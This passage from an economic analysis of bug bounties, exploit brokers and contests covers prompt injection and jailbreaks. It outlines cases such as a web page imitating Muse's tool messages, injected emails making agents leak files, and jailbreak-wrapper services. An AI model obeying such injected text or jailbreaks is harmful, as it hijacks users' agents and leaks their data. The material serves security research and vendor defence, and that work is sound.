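- the full context, meaning every message, email, file and saved note the model could read, and the system prompt if the reporter knows it;
- the number of tries, including all the failures, and the number of successes;
- the test for success, chosen before the trials began, and who or what applied it;
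- the results of the same task without the attack.

The reporter should start each attempt in a new conversation, with the memory restored to its original state. If a language model judged the results, people should check some of its verdicts. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), three people checked a sample and settled disagreements by majority vote.

Suppose a report describes an injected sentence that made an agent email a file to a stranger in 14 of 40 new conversations. The agent never did this in 40 conversations without the sentence. The true rate with the sentence is then probably between 20 and 50 percent. If the vendor's staff reproduce the failure in three of ten tries, they have good reason to believe the report. If they can't reproduce it in any of the ten, they should suspect a difference in version or settings, because bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A screen recording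 of one success would not give them a rate, so they couldn't tell whether ten failed tries were just bad luck.

### OpenAI's 50 percent rule

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty programme for safety problems that may not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It accepts injections in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time", but OpenAI's announcement did not specify the number of trials. The top rewards also require "consistently reproducible issues", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

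Running more trials reduces the role of chance in whether an attack is accepted. Suppose a reviewer tries an attack ten times and accepts it if it succeeds at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40 percent will pass about 37 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 percent will pass about 83 percent of the time. With 100 trials and a pass mark of 50, those pass rates become about 3 percent and 98 percent.

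A small number of trials also makes it easy to choose a flattering result. If an attack works 40 percent of the time, a reporter who runs three sets of ten trials has about a 75 percent chance that at least one set will reach the pass mark. The vendor can prevent this by running its own trials or asking for the complete record.

OpenAI could instead require statistical evidence that the true rate is above half, but that would be much stricter. *Breaking the Assumptions* calculates that, at the usual 95 percent standard, even an attack that succeeds every time needs at least six trials. With ten trials, an attack would need at least nine successes, and one with a true rate of 60 percent would reach nine only about 5 percent of the time.

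### Is a threshold a good idea?

A threshold saves staff a lot of time. If an attack works half the time, five tries give a 97 percent chance of seeing it work at least once, so a reviewer can usually confirm a good report in ten minutes and reject a false one almost as fast. This helps programmes that receive large numbers of AI-generated reports. Reporters also know before they submit whether their finding is likely to qualify. Staff can check a repair with a few tries too, which would be far too few for a failure that happens once in a hundred.

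The success rate is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 49 percent of the time falls short of OpenAI's rule, yet it would hijack about 4,900 of 10,000 assistants that read it. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each success does. A 2 percent chance that an agent sends out a company's payroll may well be worse than a 90 percent chance that it signs someone up for a newsletter.

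Reliability matters more to some attackers than to others. An unreliable attack is worth little to someone who wants one executive's files, because a failed attempt could alert the victim and there may be no second chance. A criminal who sends the same email to thousands of people can tolerate a low success rate. So can someone who is able to retry in private, because a text that works 20 percent of the time will work at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time.

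A strict threshold could also encourage researchers to delay their reports. Someone who finds a serious attack that works 20 percent of the time earns nothing by reporting it as it is, and may spend another week making it more effective. The vendor then learns of the defect later, when a more dangerous version already exists.

Staff time is a weaker reason for a threshold if the vendor can automate the trials. Software could run an agent 299 times overnight in a test environment, although somebody would still have to set up the inbox and web pages the attack needs. A threshold therefore seems sensible for deciding which reports get a quick manual check, but not for rejecting everything below it. A vendor could accept a rarer failure when the possible harm is severe and the reporter supplies a complete record of the trials. For an attack that can spread by email, the vendor should also multiply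 the success rate by the number of users likely to receive it.

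## What do exploit brokers, contests and criminal sellers pay?

An attack that fails half the time, or that the vendor may soon block, should sell for less than one that works every time for years. A simple formula shows how much less and what else affects the price.

### What an exploit is worth to a buyer

Suppose an exploit would bring its buyer a gain of b dollars a month if it always worked, but it works only a share r of the time. Rivals who have the same exploit may take some of the gain, leaving the buyer a share e. Finally, let s be the chance that an exploit that works this month still works next month. The buyer expects to gain e·r·b in the first month, s times as much in the second, s² times as much in the third, and so on. These amounts add up to

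V = e·r·b / (1 − s).

The average life of the exploit is 1/(1 − s) months, so s = 0.9 means ten months and s = 0.95 means twenty.

The buyer should pay no more than V or the cost of a substitute, whichever is lower. If they could get the same result by hiring someone to find another exploit for $200,000, they should pay at most $200,000, even if V is higher.

The inputs in this table are invented.

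| | Gain per month (b) | Reliability (r) | Monthly survival (s) | Share left by rivals (e) | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable exploit with one owner | $100,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | $900,000 |
| Unreliable attack that many people know | $100,000 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | $60,000 |

The second attack lasts twice as long, but it works only a third as often and rivals take nine-tenths of the gain, so it is worth a fifteenth as much as the first. It would be worth $30,000 if it lasted only ten months, and $600,000 if the buyer had it to themselves for the full twenty months.

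Rivals and substitutes lower the price in different ways. If ten thieves know how to empty the same account, the first to arrive takes everything, so e is low for each of them. If ten criminals use the same jailbreak to write phishing emails, they hardly interfere with each other, but none of them will pay much for the jailbreak if a similar one is free.

Pesoli and colleagues listed the factors that affect a price without saying how they combine. This formula is one simple way to combine most of them, though it ignores legal risk and the cost of carrying out the attack. It also assumes that an attack's survival doesn't depend on how much it is used. In practice, someone who heavily uses an attack on a hosted model gains more each month but gives the vendor more chances to notice it. The value of r also depends on the buyer. For a buyer who can retry in private, r is the chance of eventually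 succeeding, which may be close to 1 even for an unreliable attack.

### Offers and sales

Brokers advertise some of their prices, but these are usually the most they would pay for an exploit that meets every condition. Sales are private, and their prices become public mainly through court cases, leaks and journalism.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects about 150 figures for offers and sales. It is useful because it tries to separate the two, but AI agents did much of the compiling, and some of the dates conflict. For example, it dates US sanctions on the Russian broker Operation Zero to 26 February 2026 but cites a news article about them from 24 February. Anyone relying on a particular figure should check the original source.

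The phone and browser offers from Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, also appear in SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*.

| Exploit and buyer | Price | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, Crowdfense, 2024 | $5 million to $7 million | Public offer |
| Android, Crowdfense, 2024 | Up to $5 million | Public offer |
| iMessage or WhatsApp, Crowdfense, 2024 | $3 million to $5 million | Public offer |
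| Safari, Crowdfense, 2024 | Up to $3.5 million | Public offer |
| Chrome, Crowdfense, 2024 | Up to $3 million | Public offer |
| Full iPhone or Android chain, Operation Zero, 2023 | Up to $20 million | Public offer |
| Full Telegram chain, Operation Zero, 2025 | Up to $4 million | Public offer |
| iPhone 5C chain, FBI, 2016 | $900,000 | Sale, from press reports |
| Eight stolen exploits, Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total | Sale, from a US criminal case |
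| Windows, exclusive, Hacking Team, 2014 | $95,000 | Sale, from leaked emails |
| Flash, non-exclusive, Hacking Team, 2013 | $45,000 | Sale, from leaked emails |

Offers for phone exploits have risen a lot. In 2019, Crowdfense offered $3 million for an exploit that could take over an iPhone or Android phone without the user clicking anything, according to Security Affairs. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade who attribute the rise to the extra time and skill that exploits now require. In the formula's terms, a substitute costs more to find, so sellers can charge more for the exploit they have.

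The $20 million offer is harder to interpret because Operation Zero announced it on social media and nobody is known to have collected it. According to the compilation, the firm cut the offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. But the TechCrunch article cited for this appears, from its title, to be about a new startup offering $20 million, so the cut is doubtful.

The eight stolen exploits came from Peter Williams, who had been general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Operation Zero paid him an average of about $162,000 for each. The compilation compares this with the $20 million offer and calls the 124-fold gap the most important figure in the modern market. I don't think the comparison supports that. The offer was for a complete chain that takes over a phone, while the eight exploits may have been much less powerful. Williams was also selling stolen goods,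 which probably weakened his bargaining position.

Smaller sales give better evidence of how buyers negotiate. Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit whose seller had asked for $150,000, and $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000. It paid for one Flash exploit in stages, with half the price up front and the rest in two monthly instalments. This protects the buyer if the later payments depend on the exploit still working. Under those terms, if a $45,000 exploit had a 90% chance of surviving each month, its seller could expect to receive about $41,700 on average.

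The value of an exploit also depends on who wants it. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux exploit to a US agency. The agency offered him $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version, then paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. The FBI paid $900,000 for a way into an iPhone 5C after the San Bernardino attack. It already had the phone, so it cared little whether the exploit would still work a year later.

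Exclusivity can also raise the price. In 2024 someone on a criminal forum advertised an exploit for FortiOS, the software on a line of corporate firewalls, for about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive rights. These were asking prices, and the exploit may never have sold. But a seller who expected at least three buyers would have earned more by selling to all of them at the lower price.

### No prompt injections on the price lists

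*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* includes no broker offers or past sales for prompt injections, jailbreaks or any other defect that needs a language model. Many of the offers come from Zerodium, an older broker, and date from 2015 to 2019, before products like ChatGPT existed. The lists from Crowdfense and Operation Zero are better evidence because they appeared after prompt injection became known, but they date from 2023 to 2025.

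People may still sell such defects even though these lists don't name them. Brokers can make private offers, and Crowdfense's 2024 programme covers enterprise software and any "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities". A prompt injection that reads a company's files through its AI assistant might qualify for that programme.

Some governments would surely find such an attack useful. An agency that could have used EchoLeak undetected for a year might have paid well for it.

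The seller of a prompt injection against a hosted assistant can't credibly promise that it will keep working, because the vendor may change the assistant at any time. Buyers also can't keep a copy of the vulnerable version to test privately, as the buyer of a phone exploit can by keeping a phone with the vulnerable software. Pesoli and colleagues cite a RAND study that found that ordinary zero-days can survive for years.

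Spies also have other ways to read email. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, list prices of $10,000 to $75,000 for breaking into one inbox. A leaked 2016 price list from the Israeli firm NSO Group lists $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, for a combined price of $115,000 per phone. These services include far more than an exploit, but their prices limit what a customer with a few targets would pay for an injection. Someone who wanted to read thousands of inboxes might pay a lot more.

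### Pwn2Own's AI categories

The Zero Day Initiative, the bug bounty programme of the security firm Trend Micro, runs a hacking contest called Pwn2Own. Contestants attack fully updated products on stage, and the vendors then get the details so they can fix the bugs. The contest added its first AI category in Berlin in 2025, with six targets. The initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* describes the category as going "well beyond just prompt injections". Contestants had to run their own code on the target to win.

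Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) names two of the flaws contestants found in that category, both ordinary bugs. One was a memory error in the database Redis. The other let an attacker gain extra privileges through Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to graphics chips.

For the May 2026 contest, the organisers split AI into four categories with 13 targets. The table shows the prize for the first contestant to break into each product. The last two columns are totals of the daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026).

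| Category | Targets and first prizes | Entries that worked | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI databases | Chroma $20,000; Postgres pgvector $30,000; Oracle Autonomous AI Database $40,000 | 1 | $20,000 |
| Coding agents | Claude Code and Codex $40,000 each; Cursor $30,000 | 10 | $205,000 |
| Local inference (programs that run models or pass requests to them) | Ollama, LiteLLM, LM Studio and Llama.cpp $40,000 each | 6 | $153,750 |
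| Nvidia software | Megatron Bridge $20,000; Dynamo $40,000; Container Toolkit $40,000 in the March rules, though the winner got $50,000 | 6 | $117,500 |

So 23 AI entries worked and earned about $496,000, out of nearly $1.3 million for the whole contest.

The results don't show how many of the 23 used the model. Childs names the type of flaw for ten of them, and all are familiar types, such as a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and a path traversal, in which a crafted file name reaches files outside the permitted folder. Attacks on the coding agents are the most likely to have used the model, because contestants had to attack through something the agent would handle, such as a web page or a code repository. But Childs names the flaw in only two of the ten coding-agent entries. One was a failure to neutralise special control characters,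 and the other let an outsider control something that the program should have controlled itself. Exploiting even ordinary flaws like these might have required the model to read a malicious file first.

The details remain secret, but Trend Micro gives a general explanation. It blames the developer tools that the agents rely on, some of which have old features that are now dangerous. It also says that agents ask users to accept risks that the users may be unable to judge. This suggests that many of the bugs were in the software around the model.

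Five of the ten successful entries against coding agents were collisions, meaning someone had already reported the bug or used it earlier in the contest. Only one of the 13 successful entries against browsers, operating systems and other non-AI products used a known bug, and that entry also used a new one. Childs lists two collisions on Claude Code on the last day, each of which still earned $20,000. The sample is small, but different people seem to find the same bugs in coding agents easily. A buyer would have trouble keeping such a bug exclusive, and could probably find a substitute cheaply.

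All the teams that Trend Micro's writer spoke to had used language models in their work, and many had used coding agents to look for bugs. The agents raised a lot of false alarms but worked fast. If they make bugs cheaper to find, they also lower the price of substitutes. Frequent updates are another problem for sellers, because a contestant may spend weeks on an exploit for Ollama and then find that it fails on the latest version.

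### What the contest won't buy

The Berlin rules excluded jailbreaks and other model outputs that "do not cross security boundaries", but an injection that made a coding agent run an attacker's code outside its permitted area could apparently still qualify. In the rules for the October 2026 contest in Ireland, Zero Day Initiative excluded "Prompts that coerce a model into performing malicious actions" and said that prompts in an entry should work regardless of the model. The prize for Claude Code or Codex remained $40,000, but a contestant now had to find a separate flaw in the agent's software. Features of the underlying developer tools also no longer counted as flaws by themselves.

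The rules don't explain the change. One reason may be that contestants get only three ten-minute attempts. If each attempt allowed only one try, an attack that works 90 percent of the time would almost certainly succeed on stage, while one that works 20 percent of the time would fail all three more often than not. The organisers would also have trouble deciding whether two differently worded prompts used the same defect, and so whether the second was a collision.

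The Berlin contest offered extra money for abusing a language model in one product. A contestant who broke into a Microsoft 365 application could earn another $50,000 by also exploiting Copilot (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules, the contestant could do this by stealing data or by making Copilot take at least two unauthorised actions, such as sending emails as the victim. But the contestant first had to run code on the application, which had its own $150,000 prize. EchoLeak would have earned nothing, because it stole data without running any code. The daily results list no attempt on a Microsoft 365 application, so nobody won the bonus.

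Contest prizes are a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because the sponsor sets them in advance and winners also get publicity. At the contest in Ireland, the prize for taking over a phone through WhatsApp without the user clicking anything was $300,000, at most a tenth of what Crowdfense had offered for a WhatsApp exploit. Prizes are more useful for comparing products within one contest. At the Berlin contest, the first prize for Codex was $40,000, while an attack on the Edge browser won $175,000 and one on Microsoft Exchange, an email server, won $200,000.

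Contests can also supply attackers with exploits. China's Tianfu Cup passes vulnerabilities to the state, and an iPhone exploit that won $200,000 there in 2018 was later used against Uyghurs.

Contests that do pay for prompt injections offer much less. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for beating published defences, which works out at $500 per challenge, although the organisers wanted research data, not an exclusive attack on a live product.

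### Jailbreaks on criminal forums

Criminals have traded jailbreaks for years. In 2023 the security firm Kaspersky counted 249 offers to distribute or sell sets of jailbreak prompts, according to Claremont Graduate University's *The AI Data Broker Economy* (2025). The count doesn't measure how many people bought them, and several offers could have been for the same prompts.

ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes similar offers from June 2026. One seller on Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A user of a criminal forum said that Telegram channels and bots sold jailbreak prompts cheaply. Neither gave a price. ZeroFox, which sells monitoring of such forums, does not report testing any of the jailbreaks.

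On 10 June, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have extracted its system prompt and bypassed its restrictions on security topics. The user posted a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and instructions. If the file worked, other forum members had little reason to pay for an equivalent jailbreak. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 jailbreaks, though its report covers only the first week after the release.

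Jailbreaks are also awkward to sell because they are usually just text. A buyer wants to see that the text works before paying, but anyone who has seen it can copy it. After a sale, the buyer can post or resell it, and any use on a hosted model may reveal it to the vendor. Phone exploit brokers face some of these problems too, but when millions of dollars are at stake they can pay for testing and contracts, which would cost more than a cheap prompt.

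Some sellers avoid this by selling a service. The customer types a request into a website, which adds a jailbreak and sends both to an ordinary commercial model. The customer never sees the jailbreak, and the seller can replace it when it stops working. A subscription may therefore last much longer than any single jailbreak it uses.

Researchers at Indiana University have studied these malicious services, which they call Mallas. Claremont Graduate University's article reproduces network traffic from one of them, EscapeGPT, showing that it depended on a commercial OpenAI model. The article says that many sellers present such wrappers around commercial models as new criminal models, and that others offer no evidence that their product exists. It adds that the jailbreaks have low success rates and become useless within days or weeks. That may be true of particular prompts, but the article cites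 no measurements, and published jailbreak techniques have often lasted much longer.

The article gives no asking prices for jailbreaks, so the word "cheaply" on a forum is about the only price evidence in either source. This evidence is weak, but it fits the formula, because a jailbreak can be very useful to a criminal and still sell for little if free ones do the same job.

### Stolen accounts are a separate product

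Criminals also sell access to language models through stolen accounts and keys. A key is a secret code that lets a program use a hosted model. The provider charges the key's owner for that use, so someone who buys a stolen key gets the model at the owner's expense and may be harder to trace. The theft does not involve a defect in the model. A thief could sell a stolen key for a weather service in the same way, and the owner could stop the misuse of either key by cancelling it.

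Stolen model access and jailbreaks are easy to confuse because one service may include both. Claremont Graduate University's article reports a hypothesis that many criminal chatbots send customers' requests to ordinary models through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak added. If so, the monthly fee pays for the account, the website, some promised anonymity and the jailbreak. To estimate how much of the fee is for the jailbreak, one would need to know the price of the same stolen access without it.

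## What do vendors pay for prompt injection?

Brokers' public price lists don't include prompt injections, but Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta publish rewards for outsiders who report certain ones, with top awards from $7,500 to $130,000. The amount depends mostly on what the attacker can do to somebody else. The same hidden sentence could earn nothing in an assistant that only summarises text, but a large reward in one that can unlock the user's front door.

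### A price for the harm

The August 2026 version of Meta's *Payout guidelines* lists a group of awards that evidently covers AI products. Meta offers up to $130,000 for access to private user content, $30,000 for sensitive internal data, and $20,000 for triggering dangerous actions or changing sensitive data. "Prompt smuggling", which seems to mean getting hidden instructions into a model's input, earns at most $5,000. An injection that exposes a user's private content can therefore earn up to 26 times the maximum for prompt smuggling alone.

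Meta also pays up to $130,000 for an ordinary bug that lets an attacker take over a Facebook or Instagram account, so the maximum is the same whether the attacker reaches private content through prompt injection or through the login system. On its bounty site, Meta promises to pay for the "maximum security impact found internally". This appears to mean that a researcher who demonstrates a small leak gets a larger award if Meta's engineers find that the flaw could have exposed much more. This policy suits prompt injection because a harmless demonstration and a serious attack may differ by a few words.

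Google opened a separate bounty programme for AI products in October 2025 and sorted the products into tiers. The top tier includes the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace apps, such as Gmail. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 in this tier and up to $15,000 in the next for attacks that change a victim's account or data, which it calls "rogue actions". It pays up to $15,000 in either tier for attacks that steal sensitive data. According to Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*, a short summary of press coverage, bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single award to $30,000, and context manipulation earns at most $5,000.

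Google would probably classify a report as context manipulation if it showed only that an attacker could plant a false note in an assistant's memory. If the researcher also showed that the note later made the assistant change the victim's data, the same defect might earn four times as much, because Google promises the highest reward a report qualifies for. Researchers therefore have a good reason to demonstrate an attack's consequences, which also helps Google judge the danger.

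### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are outside the scope of Google's AI programme, but TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* describes the programme as focusing on risks like prompt injection. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* repeats an example of a rogue action that Google would reward, in which an indirect prompt makes Google Home unlock a door.

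The accounts are consistent if the exclusion covers only direct injection. Google says a bounty programme is the wrong way to handle "content-related issues", which people can report from inside each product. A user who types an injection into Gemini and gets rude text back has produced bad content that nobody else need see. But if a stranger's email makes Gemini unlock someone's door, the harm comes from that action, regardless of what Gemini writes.

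Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* is more explicit and normally refuses injections that have no "security impact on users other than the attacker". In late 2024, Microsoft described these as attacks that affect only the attacker's own decisions or produce content "shown only to the attacker". Under either wording, an injection typed by the attacker could qualify if it made Copilot reveal another customer's files.

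The table gives the main rules for the four vendors. Jailbreaks, which most of these programmes turn away, have separate arrangements.

| Programme and date of rules | Top award for an injection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI products, October 2025 | $20,000 for a rogue action, $15,000 for data theft; up to $30,000 with bonuses | The attack must harm a user or the service, beyond producing bad content |
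| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | $8,000 for "inference manipulation"; the programme as a whole pays $250 to $30,000 | Must affect someone other than the attacker; no leaks of the system prompt; no patterns for which Microsoft is investigating broad mitigations |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | $7,500 | Must work at least half the time and have a clear remedy |
| Meta's Muse agent, September 2026 | $130,000 for an injection affecting one user; the programme as a whole pays up to $300,000 | Meta's general guidelines allow deductions for anything that limits the attack |

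Microsoft pays the $30,000 at the top of its range for flaws such as code injection, in which the attacker's own code runs on the system. Awards for inference manipulation, the category closest to prompt injection, range from $250 for a moderate flaw with a poor report to $8,000 for a critical flaw with an excellent report. A report that fits several categories gets the highest award among them, so an injection that exposed someone's conversations might count as information disclosure and earn up to $12,000.

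Those rates apply to the consumer version of Copilot. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant that EchoLeak affected, Microsoft ran a programme from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. The awards were much the same, but moderate flaws earned nothing. Microsoft (2025) reports that the first Zero Day Quest, which focused on Copilot and cloud services, drew more than 600 submissions and paid over $1.6 million. Most of that money could have gone to ordinary cloud flaws, so the total doesn't show what Microsoft pays for prompt injections.

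Top awards are also much higher than typical ones. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the programme had paid two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after its launch. Two rewards are too few to establish a going rate, but OpenAI's older programme for ordinary security bugs, which then paid up to $100,000, had also averaged only $590.95 over the previous three months.

### Paying only for what can be fixed

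When OpenAI opened its first bounty programme in 2023, it asked people to report model safety problems elsewhere because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. By March 2026, OpenAI was willing to pay for some of these problems, and its announcement lists indirect injection as an accepted category. OpenAI will consider rewarding reports of other flaws if there is a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

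The programme's detailed rules extend the idea to every report. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that an issue must be one that OpenAI can address through a clear set of steps, and quotes OpenAI as saying, "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A report that ChatGPT sometimes obeys strangers' emails would probably not qualify, even though it accurately describes the underlying weakness. ShadowLeak had a specific fix, because OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, and the bypass that came next had one too. Under this rule, OpenAI therefore rewards researchers for finding one route to the harm at a time.

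I still think the rule is reasonable. If OpenAI paid for every proof that its models can be fooled, people could keep collecting rewards for showing something it already knows. Closing a route does protect users from attacks that depend on it.

Microsoft's rules address a similar problem by excluding "patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". Suppose Microsoft is working on a general defence against images that carry stolen data out in their addresses. A researcher who finds another place in Copilot where such an image loads may get nothing, because the defence should cover that place too. The clause was in the rules by December 2024 and was still there in 2026.

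The Copilot clause goes well beyond the normal treatment of duplicates. Microsoft pays in full for ordinary bugs that its own staff already know about, but under this clause it can refuse to pay for an attack that nobody has reported before if the attack belongs to a pattern under investigation. Researchers can't easily know which patterns those are. If a researcher expects an $8,000 award but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the clause applies, the report is worth $4,800 on average. The exclusion has no stated time limit, and an investigation could last a long time when nobody has a complete remedy. Meanwhile, the attacks still work, and the people most likely to find new ones have less reason to look. Microsoft says that excluded findings "typically" earn nothing, which leaves it free to pay for a serious one.

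Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between security vulnerabilities, where a loophole needs a fix, and abuse risks, which are often inherent to a useful feature and need protections that limit misuse. Google handled its AI reports under this programme until October 2025. In 2024, it paid over $290,000 for more than 250 valid abuse bugs, or somewhat over $1,100 each, while the top award for Chrome was $250,000 (Google, 2025).

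### Meta's awards for Muse

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. It can read its user's email and calendar, shop, and run commands on a virtual machine (a simulated computer on Meta's servers, separate for each user). According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent works in an isolated part of the virtual machine and never receives the real login details for connected services. All its dealings with the outside world go through a separate program, the Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

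Meta opened its private bounty for Muse to everyone on launch day. The largest award is $300,000, with up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. "One user" presumably means the attack harms the person whose agent reads the malicious text but doesn't break into anyone else's machine. An attacker could still put that text on a popular web page and harm thousands of people one at a time, so the number of users an injection affects may be hard to determine.

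On 2 November, Meta published details of five awards, which eWEEK describes in *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The last column shows the result of the replacement test for each award.

| What the researcher found | Award | Does the defect need a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| An authentication flaw that exposed conversations and access tokens | $300,000 | No |
| A web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool | $90,000 | Yes |
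| Specially formatted text that got one-time passcodes past an email filter | $90,000 | Partly |
| An Android app that could load an attacker's page with special privileges | $50,000 | No |
| A way to run code through the Mac app's updater, for an attacker who already had access to the computer | $1,000 | No |

The largest award was for a flaw in Muse's servers that did not involve the model. A local relay program added a header, a line of information attached to a web request, and the servers treated any request with that header as internal. When Meta moved the system, a second relay came into use and requests from outside began to carry the same header. About four months before the launch, a researcher used this to reach conversations and tokens on machines that Meta's staff were testing. Meta shut down the service and stopped automatically trusting local requests. The same flaw would have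 exposed ordinary files on machines with no agent.

The $90,000 injection closely resembles ChatInject. A malicious page contained text that looked like messages from Muse's browsing tool, and the agent then took actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Fixed code would distinguish the tool's messages from the page's text.

The award for the passcode filter is harder to classify. Many websites email a short code to confirm a login, and Meta's filter was supposed to remove these codes from emails. A filter can fail in any program, but the failure matters much more when a stranger may be able to direct the agent reading the emails, because the stranger could request a code and have the agent pass it on.

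The injection earned about 70 percent of the maximum payout that Meta advertised at launch. The difference may be due to deductions for mitigating factors, which Meta's guidelines allow. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) describes rules for advertising tools that include deductions for attacks that require user action. The private programme might also have had a different maximum.

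Another Muse flaw shows why user actions affect the price. On 25 September, Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described a flaw that an outside researcher reported through the bounty. It could give an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* adds that the user had to ask Muse to open or summarise a malicious page and then press "allow" on a security notice. Meta lowered the flaw's severity rating and made the warning more prominent.

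Meta says it has fixed the flaws it disclosed in November. Its classifiers now reportedly detect the original attack that imitated tool messages, along with 100 variations of it. eWEEK notes that Meta gave no independent confirmation or false-alarm rate. Detecting those variations is also weak evidence that the classifiers would catch attackers who adapt. Yet Meta paid $90,000 for a defect it could apparently only partly fix.

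The Muse programme has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, an average of $18,750. The five awards in the table account for $531,000 of that, so the other 59 findings averaged about $11,300. The total includes ordinary bugs, so $18,750 isn't the average price of an injection. Across all its products, Meta paid over $4 million for almost 800 valid reports in 2025, or roughly $5,000 each. About 10 percent of the more than 630 Muse submissions were valid, compared with 6 percent of the 13,000 that Meta received in 2025. The early Muse researchers were a selected group, which may explain some of the difference.

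Meta offers more for an attack that could reach beyond one user. It would pay $300,000 for a way to escape from a Muse virtual machine, according to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, which relays a report by 404 Media. An escape could let one customer reach Meta's internal databases or other people's machines. Meta's engineers found several such flaws in the weeks before the launch and worked nights and weekends to fix them.

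### Google's 2025 payments

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company's vulnerability reward program (VRP) paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million, over 40 percent more than in 2024. This matches the widely reported total of $17.1 million, but the review does not give a separate total for AI.

Press reports agree that about $890,000 went to AI flaws, roughly 5 percent of the total. SecurityWeek attributes the whole amount to the new AI programme, but heise online's *Google* says that programme paid only $390,000 of it, and TechRadar says $350,000. SecurityWeek probably worded its claim loosely, since the new programme existed for less than three months of 2025 and Google had previously paid for AI flaws under its abuse programme. For comparison, Chrome researchers earned $3.7 million, cloud researchers $3.57 million, and Android and device researchers $2.9 million.

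A small total may reflect fewer reports and newer products rather than lower rewards. Google's figures for its invitation-only hacking events in 2025 allow a better comparison.

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Tokyo | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
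| Several products, Mexico City | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

AI reports earned less than half as much as cloud reports, but slightly more than reports at the other two events. The Tokyo figures cover flaws in AI products, which may include ordinary bugs as well as injections. Still, they are weak evidence that AI flaws generally earn less.

### Prices for ordinary bugs in 2026

Google changed its Chrome and Android rewards in 2026 because AI tools had made many bugs easier to find. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Chrome's basic award for a memory error is now $500, and more for flaws that are easier to reach and exploit. Some awards are a tenth of what they were. Google's own tools can now explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it prefers short reports that prove a bug exists to long analyses.

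Google still offers up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome, and a bonus of the same amount for bypassing MiraclePtr, a defence against one common type of memory error. For Android, it raised the top award from $1 million to $1.5 million. To earn that, a researcher must break into the Titan M security chip of a Pixel phone without any action by the owner, and keep control of it. The maximum award for stealing data from the phone's secure hardware rose from $250,000 to $375,000. Google now pays less for common bugs and more for rare, powerful exploits. It expects to pay out more in 2026 than in 2025.

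OpenAI raised the rewards in its programme for ordinary security bugs on the same day that Meta published the Muse awards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in ChatGPT or another core product now earns a base award of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Before the change, OpenAI had paid a team from Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let people read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

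The $172,000 comes from multiplying the exceptional award by three bonuses. Punto Informatico gives a factor of 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The total implies another 1.15 for a researcher at the top of OpenAI's loyalty scheme:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

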